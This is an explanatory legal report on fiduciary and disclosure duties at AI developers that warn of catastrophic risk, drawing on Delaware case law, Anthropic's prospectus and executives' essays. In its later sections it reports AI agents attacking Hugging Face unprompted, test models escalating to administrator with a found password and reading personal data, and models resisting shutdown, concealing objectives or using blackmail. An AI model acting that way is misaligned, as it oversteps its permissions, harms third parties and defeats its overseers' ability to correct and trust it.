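# Corporate duties of executives, directors and investors when an AI developer warns that its own product could cause a catastrophe

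## Who owes duties to whom inside an AI company?

The chief executives of the largest AI developers publicly warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe while they continue to develop it with investors' money. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged that AI could escape human control. The same weekend, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an essay arguing for slower progress on the most powerful systems. Umoh pointed out that week in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that both companies were still competing to make the technology more powerful. Two months later Anthropic went public with a prospectus that contained its own warnings, and sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI hopes to list in 2027, and its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion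 (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). Corporate law governs what the people who run such companies owe their investors, and securities law governs what the companies must tell those investors.

### Board, officers and shareholders

A corporation is a legal person that owns its assets and owes its debts separately from its shareholders, directors and officers. Shareholders own the stock and elect the directors. The directors, as a board, oversee the company and appoint its officers. The officers, including the chief executive, run it day to day. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, treats this as the standard American arrangement and describes how OpenAI and Anthropic departed from it.

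The board has authority over the business. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the corporation's founding document), but they do not vote on products. An investor with several billion dollars of stock in an AI company cannot order it to release or withhold a model, but can vote against the directors, sell the stock, or sue.

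One person may belong to all three groups. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, a director and a shareholder, and his duties depend on the capacity in which he acts. He must put the company first as an officer and director, but as an ordinary shareholder he would owe no duties to anyone, because shareholders may vote and sell as they like. Size alone gave neither Amazon nor Google a duty to the other investors, although each held an Anthropic stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

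A controlling shareholder, however, does owe duties to the other shareholders, chiefly a duty not to use its power to take benefits that they do not share. A 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporation statute defines a controlling shareholder as one that has a majority of the votes in director elections, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's. Lenders neither owe nor are owed these duties. Investors who bought Anthropic's convertible notes (debt that can turn into stock), for example, had only the rights in their contracts until the notes converted.

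### Why Delaware law applies

American courts settle disputes among directors, officers and shareholders under the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock offering. Delaware law therefore determines what duties its directors owe. Most large American companies are also incorporated there. Delaware has a specialist court for these disputes, the Court of Chancery, where judges sit without juries, and a century of published decisions that lawyers can use to predict outcomes.

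The law of the state of incorporation governs only a company's internal affairs. California can still regulate how Anthropic treats its workers there, and someone injured by an AI product can sue under the ordinary law of the place where the injury happened. Federal securities law applies to any company that sells stock in the United States.

### Care and loyalty

Directors owe two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves of the important facts reasonably available and then give the decision adequate attention. Courts find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. In the classic case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a twenty-minute oral presentation by the chief executive and had not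 seen the merger documents. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had breached the duty, even though the sale price was well above the shares' market price. An AI company's board that approved a powerful model after a short talk from the chief executive, without asking for the safety team's test results, would invite the same criticism.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and without a conflicting personal interest. A director breaches it by steering a computing contract to a firm she owns, by knowingly ignoring a responsibility, or by having the company break the law because doing so is profitable. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the duty of loyalty includes the duty of oversight, which requires directors to watch for serious wrongdoing and danger. The court confirmed in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the same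 duties of care and loyalty as directors.

Directors and officers owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, not to the public. A person harmed by an AI system cannot sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty, however careless the board was, and must rely on tort law, regulators or prosecutors.

The duties also do not extend to shareholders' interests outside the company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta investor argued that most shareholders hold investments across the whole economy, so directors who raise one company's profits by harming the rest of it make their shareholders poorer. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as holders of that company's stock, regardless of the effect on their other investments.

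A director's legal duties therefore take account of harm to outsiders mostly when it also harms the company, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. That is too limited for the dangers AI executives describe, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading. A disaster that cost the world ten times as much would still cost the shareholders, as shareholders, $1.3 trillion at most, so a director who considered only their interests in the company would have no reason to weigh the rest of the damage.

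Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, concludes in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that protection has to come from outside the company. Drawing on the histories of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline, he rejects the textbook idea that shareholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims, because companies pay out profits along the way and investors often recover their capital and more from businesses that never make good the damage. He would start with strict liability for harm caused by a company's use of AI, so that victims need not prove fault, and would let courts look through subsidiaries until they reach an owner able to pay. These are proposals for legislators, and his turning to them first suggests that he expects directors' duties to give outsiders little protection.

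### The business judgment rule

Even shareholders can rarely get a court to examine whether a business decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. If the presumption holds, the court upholds the decision unless no rational business purpose could explain it. Judges say they defer to directors because judges are not business experts and see the decision only after it has gone wrong. They also reason that directors who feared paying for every failure would refuse risks that shareholders want them to take.

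A shareholder can remove the protection by showing any of the following:

- a majority of the directors who decided had a personal interest in the outcome, or answered to someone who did;
- a controlling shareholder stood on the other side of the deal or took a special benefit from it;
- the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves;
- they acted in bad faith.

When a conflict of interest removes the protection of the business judgment rule, the directors (or the controlling shareholder) usually have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair in both process and price. Approval by disinterested directors or shareholders can restore the protection in many cases. The rule also covers only decisions, which include a board's choice to do nothing about a danger it has considered, but not its failure to consider the danger at all.

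The business judgment rule protects a disinterested board that studies the evidence on a risky model, whether it then releases the model or withholds it at some cost to revenue. A court reviews how the board decided and does not form its own view of whether the model was safe.

Delaware courts generally do not treat a director's fortune in company stock as a conflict, even when safety would cost the company money. Stock gives a director the same financial interest as every other shareholder, and the duty of loyalty exists to protect that interest. A conflict requires an interest the other shareholders do not share, such as a stake in a supplier. The business judgment rule therefore still applies when directors' personal wealth depends on growth, which is the pressure that critics of AI companies worry about most.

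### Who pays, and who may sue

After the *Van Gorkom* decision alarmed directors and their insurers, Delaware's legislature in 1986 allowed corporations to add an exculpation clause to their charters, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Nearly every large company adopted one. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. Because it covers only damages, a court can still order directors to act or to refrain from acting.

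In 2022 the legislature extended the option to senior officers, but the clause can protect them only from shareholders' own claims, not from claims that belong to the company. A chief executive whose gross negligence costs the company a billion dollars can therefore still owe it damages, while an equally careless director would not.

Under *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), whether a claim belongs to the company or to its shareholders depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. If the company lost money and its shares fell as a result, the claim belongs to the company. A shareholder may pursue it only through a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. If the shareholders suffered a harm of their own, for instance because the board misled them before a vote, they can bring a direct suit and keep what they win.

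Shareholders face an extra obstacle in derivative suits because the claim belongs to the company, whose board ordinarily decides whether to sue. A shareholder must either ask the board to sue or plead specific facts showing that asking would be futile because at least half the directors could not decide impartially. Under *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), a director is not impartial if he or she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of personal liability, or lacks independence from someone in either position.

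These rules reinforce one another. Suppose a board approves a model in a hurried meeting, an attacker uses the model to shut down hospital networks, and the company pays $2 billion in settlements. Because the company bore the loss, a shareholder's suit over it is derivative. The directors may have breached their duty of care by hurrying, but the charter clause bars damages for that. Since they face no real prospect of paying, the court treats them as fit to decide whether the company should sue, and it dismisses the shareholder's case. The clause doesn't protect the officers who prepared the meeting, but the same board decides whether to sue them. For the case to proceed, the shareholder needs facts that point to disloyalty or bad faith.

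### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit corporation with shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." Delaware's PBC statute gives the affected people no duty that they can enforce, so the group that can hold directors to account is no wider than in an ordinary corporation.

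The directors of a nonprofit corporation owe duties of care and loyalty in pursuing its charitable purpose. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue them, the state attorney general enforces that purpose on the public's behalf. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, controls the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms of this arrangement in 2025.

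Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a partisan website by critics of the restructuring, counts only two of the eleven who do not, and calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest. The overlap does create a legal difficulty. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) the Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who sits on two boards owes each company undiluted loyalty. A director on both OpenAI boards must put the charitable mission first when acting for the Foundation and balance it against investors' returns when acting for the company.

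### Five companies compared

Companies also differ in who chooses the directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's entire board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Others can also remove directors, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that follows the restructuring. At Anthropic, a body of financially disinterested trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, which is four of seven seats according to The Tech Portal. Shareholders elect the rest, and the seven co-founders cast 50.1% of the votes for those seats through a jointly owned company, the Founder LLC.

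Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have no such bodies. At both companies, the founders hold most of a class of stock that carries ten votes a share. According to the companies' 2025 proxy statements, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held slightly over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's.

SpaceX entered the group when it merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shortly before a stock market listing that raised $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Musk is chief executive and chairman, and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put his share of the votes after the listing at more than 82%. He can also elect and remove the directors reserved for his class of stock, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

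SpaceX is also the exception to Delaware's dominance, since its *S-1/A* (2026) describes it as a Texas corporation. Texas wrote the business judgment rule into statute in 2025 and made it harder to overcome. A shareholder of a listed company must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The same law lets a listed company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its stock before they bring a derivative suit. The offer price values SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion, so a 3% stake would be worth about $53 billion.

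| Company | Legal form | State of incorporation | Listed in late 2026? | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group PBC) | PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware | No | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | PBC | Delaware | Yes, on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the votes held by the Founder LLC |
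| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Delaware (as of 2025) | Yes, on Nasdaq | Shareholders; Page and Brin held slightly over half the votes in 2025 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware (as of 2025) | Yes, on Nasdaq | Shareholders; Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes in 2025 |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Yes, on Nasdaq since June 2026 | Shareholders; Musk has more than 82% of the votes, and his class of stock elects some directors on its own |

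## May a chief executive warn publicly that the company's own product is dangerous?

In most circumstances, a chief executive may warn the public that the company's product could cause a catastrophe. The warning is permitted if it is honest and gives away no secrets, and if the board has the same information and has not forbidden it. These conditions come from an officer's duties, which in some respects go further than a director's.

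### What an officer owes the board

*Gantler v. Stephens*, a 2009 case on officers' duties, arose at First Niles Financial, the holding company of an Ohio savings bank. Shareholders alleged that its directors and officers had rejected a valuable chance to sell the company, reclassified its shares to benefit themselves, and misled shareholders to win approval. The Delaware Supreme Court found these allegations strong enough to overcome the business judgment rule. According to a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, the court also expressly affirmed for the first time that officers owe the same duties as directors.

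Some lawyers think the court blurred a real difference between officers and directors. In a commentary, the law firm Allen Matkins objects that officers are agents of the corporation and directors are not, citing Deborah DeMott, a scholar of agency law. An agent acts for someone else (the principal) and under the principal's control. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that American courts often follow, an agent must pass on important facts and obey lawful instructions. For a chief executive, the principal is the company, and the board gives the instructions.

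An executive who wants to warn the public should therefore take four steps in order.

1. **Inform the board.** The directors need to hear about the danger before the newspapers do, along with the evidence and the doubts of the staff who gathered it. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting firm, negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal that could have raised his pay about fivefold. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed. That case concerned a conflict of interest, but safety failures can matter just as much to a board, and an officer's duty of oversight also requires reporting red flags upward.
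2. **Have authority to speak.** Chief executives can usually discuss the business without asking permission each time. The board can narrow that authority, and a costly promise or a new political position calls for its specific backing.
3. **Speak truthfully.** In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information breach their duties even when they are not asking for a vote. An executive may neither invent a danger nor play down a known one. Securities law adds further rules, including limits on what a company may say around a share offering.
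4. **Protect confidential information.** Trade secrets, legal advice and unpublished test results belong to the company. This restricts AI executives considerably, because the most convincing evidence of danger may be a test result that only the company can choose to release.

### A shareholder's challenge to Disney's public statements

The nearest precedent is about a political statement. In early 2022, Florida's legislature was considering House Bill 1557, which restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. The Walt Disney Company, one of the state's largest employers, took no public position at first. On March 7 its chief executive, Robert Chapek, defended that approach in a staff memo, which employees and creative partners called weak. At a special board meeting the next day, Chapek and another executive discussed the company's response and took directors' questions.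 On March 9 Chapek told the annual shareholder meeting that Disney opposed the bill. After Governor Ron DeSantis signed it on March 28, Disney announced that it wanted the law repealed or struck down.

Florida retaliated against Disney. A 1967 law had let the company largely govern the 25,000 acres around Walt Disney World through a special district with a county's powers. Legislators voted in April 2022 to dissolve the district. They later dropped that plan, but the state took control of the district's board in 2023. Disney's share price fell from $145.70 on March 1, 2022, to $91.84 on July 14.

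Kenneth Simeone, a Disney shareholder since 1973, demanded internal records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets shareholders inspect them for a proper purpose. He suspected that directors and officers had put their own politics ahead of shareholders' interests, or had ignored a known risk of retaliation. To get records for investigating wrongdoing, a shareholder needs only some evidence that makes the suspicion credible, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law.

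In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023), Vice Chancellor Will ruled against Simeone on three independent grounds. First, his stated purposes were not really his own, since lawyers had recruited him, an advocacy group was advancing the costs, and he testified that he wanted only to know who had made the decision. Second, he had no credible evidence of wrongdoing. Third, Disney had already given him the relevant board minutes and policies.

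Will's reasoning on wrongdoing is what matters for AI companies. She called speaking or staying silent on public policy "an ordinary business decision." Disney's directors could reasonably believe that the goodwill of employees and creative partners supported long-term profits, and some directors' ties to a gay-rights organization did not create a conflict of interest. The fall in the share price did not by itself prove wrongdoing, and the only analyst report Simeone cited attributed it to streaming losses and a decline across the media industry. No one had specifically threatened the special district before Chapek spoke, and a legislator first raised its repeal publicly three weeks later.

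Will also gave weight to the board's deliberations. She quoted Strine's view that directors should decide a company's political positions based on the issue's direct relevance to the company, not simply on the chief executive's opinion. The case would therefore give less support to a chief executive who speaks without consulting the board.

*Simeone* is a trial court's ruling on access to records, so it did not decide a claim for damages. This makes it more useful to executives, because a shareholder who cannot show enough to see the documents is unlikely to show enough to win a suit. The dangers of an AI company's own models are also far more relevant to its business than a school law was to Disney's. But a warning that the company's own product is dangerous can do more direct commercial damage than Disney's position on the law, and a board would need to consider that.

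### Amodei's essay and the industry's replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He thought this had sharply accelerated progress since the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

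He made three proposals:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made cooperation difficult.
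3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first proposal immediately. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. He wrote that development need not stop, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be," according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,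 Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This position is much weaker than Amodei's, because his worry about self-improvement applies to models a company uses internally as well as to those it releases.

Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each developer already had reason to move safely, because customers would avoid agents that ignored their instructions and companies faced liability for harm. He said in a post that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (Associated Press, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) placed him closer to Jensen Huang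 of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can."

Amodei's warning itself raises few problems under the four steps. He sits on Anthropic's board, so he could easily put his concerns to the other directors first. The incidents he relied on were already public, and he presented his forecast as a worry rather than an established fact.

Committing to embedded evaluators required more authority than issuing the warning. Outsiders with an employee's access will see confidential information, and Amodei wanted them to be able to publish their main findings without company edits, according to *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a summary of the essay in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. A chief executive should not grant that kind of access without the board's approval or a clear delegation from it.

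Amodei's second proposal also raises a competition law question. An executive can argue publicly for a slowdown, but an agreement among rivals to hold back their products may be illegal, even if its purpose is safety. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult. Altman went further and urged companies to start coordinating on safety before any legislation. Shared testing standards would carry less legal risk than an agreed limit on how fast companies may improve their models.

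### Does the warning harm the company?

A shareholder might complain that Amodei's warnings frighten customers, encourage regulation and lower the stock's value. Under *Simeone*, such a loss would not by itself be evidence of wrongdoing. The board needs a rational reason to believe that speaking serves the company, and there are several: a disaster could destroy the business, candor may reduce later accusations of concealment, and a reputation for caution may attract staff and customers.

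*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because of some responsible practice. By his account, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took more interest in the practice. He is an interested party, but a board could rationally rely on his account. The warning in the first essay also did not keep investors away from Anthropic's share offering two months later, though nobody can know what they would have paid without it.

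The defense would not protect an executive who issued a warning to damage the company, perhaps to help a rival in which he held stock, because that would breach the duty of loyalty. An executive of an ordinary corporation who said that he no longer cared what happened to its shareholders would also be in legal trouble, however sincere his concern for humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to weigh outsiders' interests.

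### Does it serve the speaker?

Critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the warnings are good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, while preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. He agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, listed "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one current reading of the essay, but took Amodei at his word.

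ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) linked the warnings to the companies' upcoming stock market listings and the midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the article that talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers such as military AI. In response, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

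Anthropic's legislative proposals partly test the charge that it wants favorable rules. According to The Decoder, large developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The proposals include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. Anthropic would bear all these duties too, which counts against the charge. But a rich company can absorb the costs more easily than a new rival that has just grown large enough for the rules to apply, and a limit on the pace of progress could help whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

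The timing and the proposals cannot show what Amodei's motives were, but fiduciary law does not require an answer. An officer is supposed to benefit the company, and a true warning that also helps to sell shares breaches no duty. The US Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that companies may even lobby together for rules that hurt their competitors without violating the main federal antitrust statute. A shareholder would have a better case if the executive had knowingly exaggerated the danger, or had used the publicity for personal gain that other shareholders did not share.

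### Is it inconsistent to warn and keep building?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Umoh used the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice" to describe the choice facing such insiders, who can leave and speak freely or stay and keep their influence. Amodei has stayed and also speaks publicly, so critics ask why he keeps building what he fears.

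Anthropic's standard answer, quoted in Lawfare, is that developing the technology it warns about is "a calculated bet." If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. Amodei told CNN that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high" and that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology (NDTV Profit, 2026). He wrote in his second essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

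The bet succeeds only if Anthropic improves other companies' behavior by more than it speeds up the race. Amodei acknowledged in his second essay that being ahead gives a company more influence over others' practices but also accelerates the field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's example leads rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he considers those practices badly inadequate. He also pointed to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example without being in first place. Amodei said Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission; thezvi agreed that it sometimes does so, but said it does not always.

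The objection is weak as a legal claim. Drug companies sell products with potentially fatal side effects, and the law expects them to disclose those effects. A board may rationally believe that a product is dangerous, that it can manage the danger, and that selling the product serves the company. The objection is still a strong criticism of Anthropic's strategy, because the strategy depends on how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

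Plaintiffs could still use Amodei's public statements as evidence. After his repeated warnings, he and his board could not easily claim they were unaware of the danger. If internal messages showed that the company's leaders had stopped believing safe AI was possible but kept building it, the promise to stop would help a plaintiff argue that they had misled shareholders.

### When the board and the chief executive disagree

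A board that dislikes its chief executive's warnings can require approval of future statements, rule out certain subjects, publish a correction or appoint another spokesperson. It cannot order the executive to lie, because an agent need obey only lawful instructions. It can dismiss the executive, subject to any severance terms in the contract. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. Disney's board removed Chapek eight months after the Florida statement, but Will's opinion does not attribute his removal to the dispute.

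If Anthropic's board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would still be a director, because in a Delaware corporation normally only those who elect directors can remove them. Meta's board has less power over its chief executive in practice, because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and directors who dismissed him over his public statements could soon lose their seats.

If the chief executive sees a danger and the board refuses to act, the executive can put the concern in writing, ask for an independent review and insist that the minutes record the discussion. An executive who is also a director can vote against the board's plan and inspect company records. The next step is to approach the people who choose the directors. At OpenAI these are the members of the Foundation's board, and at Anthropic they include the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

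Warnings can also go to regulators. Federal rules prohibit companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to the press.

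A chief executive who publishes a warning against the board's lawful instructions breaches the duty to obey and can expect to lose the job. Resigning first ends that duty but not the duty to protect confidential information. But the *Restatement* allows an agent to reveal confidential information to protect someone else's superior interest, which might cover a serious danger to the public. An executive who published confidential test results on that basis would take a considerable legal risk, because the exception has no clear boundaries.

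### No general duty to warn the public

Fiduciary law does not require executives to tell the public about a danger, even a catastrophic one. Executives do not owe their fiduciary duties to the public, and *Simeone* treats both silence and speech as business decisions. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) highlighted this part of the ruling in its commentary.

Other laws impose some narrower duties to warn. Tort law can make a seller liable for failing to warn users about a product's hidden dangers. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, and sooner when lives are in imminent danger. Securities law governs what companies must tell investors.

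Outside those rules, the chief executive must tell the board, and the board decides whether to tell anyone else. Directors might decide in good faith that a public warning would help attackers or cause panic before a fix was ready. Individual directors sometimes speak out. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did so as a new director of OpenAI, though fiduciary law did not require him to.

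## What must investors be told about a danger the company's leaders describe?

Fiduciary law usually lets executives keep quiet about a danger, but a company that sells shares to the public has much less freedom to do so. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator. Most of the document is the prospectus, which tells buyers about the business, its finances and its risks. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, and made its registration statement public on October 26.

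Federal law allows a company to sell shares in a business that might cause a catastrophe, as long as it tells buyers about the danger first. The SEC's staff review the filing and ask for changes where they find it incomplete, but they do not decide whether the business is too dangerous to own. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the agency has not vouched for its accuracy. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, called the warning about existential risk "an unusual type of disclosure" that he had not seen before, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*.

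### What Anthropic told investors

An SEC rule requires a prospectus to explain the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. Anthropic's explanation runs to about 94 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's risk factors total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering. Many of Anthropic's risk factors concern ordinary business problems, such as long-term contracts that require it to pay for computing power whether or not customers need it.

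Anthropic also disclosed more unusual risks in its S-1. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted its warning that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." The company said it was working to reduce these risks but gave no assurance that it would succeed. It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

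Anthropic also described how its own controls could fail. Models might resist being shut down, hide information or use something like blackmail to stay in operation. Some have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research. A misaligned model (one that pursues something other than what its developers intended) could corrupt that work. Flaws could then pass into later models and be "difficult to detect or remediate," according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

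NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will recognize every capability it should restrict. The company may discover some capabilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at great expense. The New Republic noted that Anthropic also told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

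Amodei's public warnings are themselves a risk factor. Anthropic said that influential politicians had criticized its executives' statements and the company's policy positions, and that it could face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It still expects to keep speaking about AI policy, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors who buy shares after reading this disclosure may find it harder to complain later that Amodei's opinions lost the company a contract.

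The filing also covered events that had already occurred. During cybersecurity tests, a testing partner mistakenly left four models connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. One model found a stored password, used it to become an administrator, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic had also delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

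The risk section grew before publication. A draft that Reuters saw in September devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, while SpaceX had used about 38 of 277. The SEC's questions may explain some of the growth. The SEC publishes that correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect.

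### When is an unlikely catastrophe material?

Companies need to disclose only material risks. The leading case is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime missed the higher price. Basic argued that the talks had been too uncertain to matter. The US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if its effect on the company would be large enough.

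Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI disaster makes Anthropic's shares worthless. The company is worth about $1.3 trillion, so the expected loss is about $13 billion. Courts do not apply the test this precisely and have set no dollar threshold, but few judges would call a risk of that size trivial. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. His estimate covers all AI, not only Anthropic's, but a company could hardly treat the subject as immaterial when its chief executive holds that view.

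By this calculation, human extinction would cost shareholders no more than Anthropic's bankruptcy. thezvi similarly noted that the company's bonds would do no better than its stock if AI killed everyone. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss to shareholders is $1.3 million, which is negligible for a company of this size. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Materiality protects people's investment decisions, and it can leave out a danger that the public would very much want to know about.

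For the same reason, information about smaller, more likely disasters is more useful to investors. A model that damages a customer's systems could lead to lawsuits, lost sales and a forced withdrawal from the market, and the shareholders would still be there to bear the cost.

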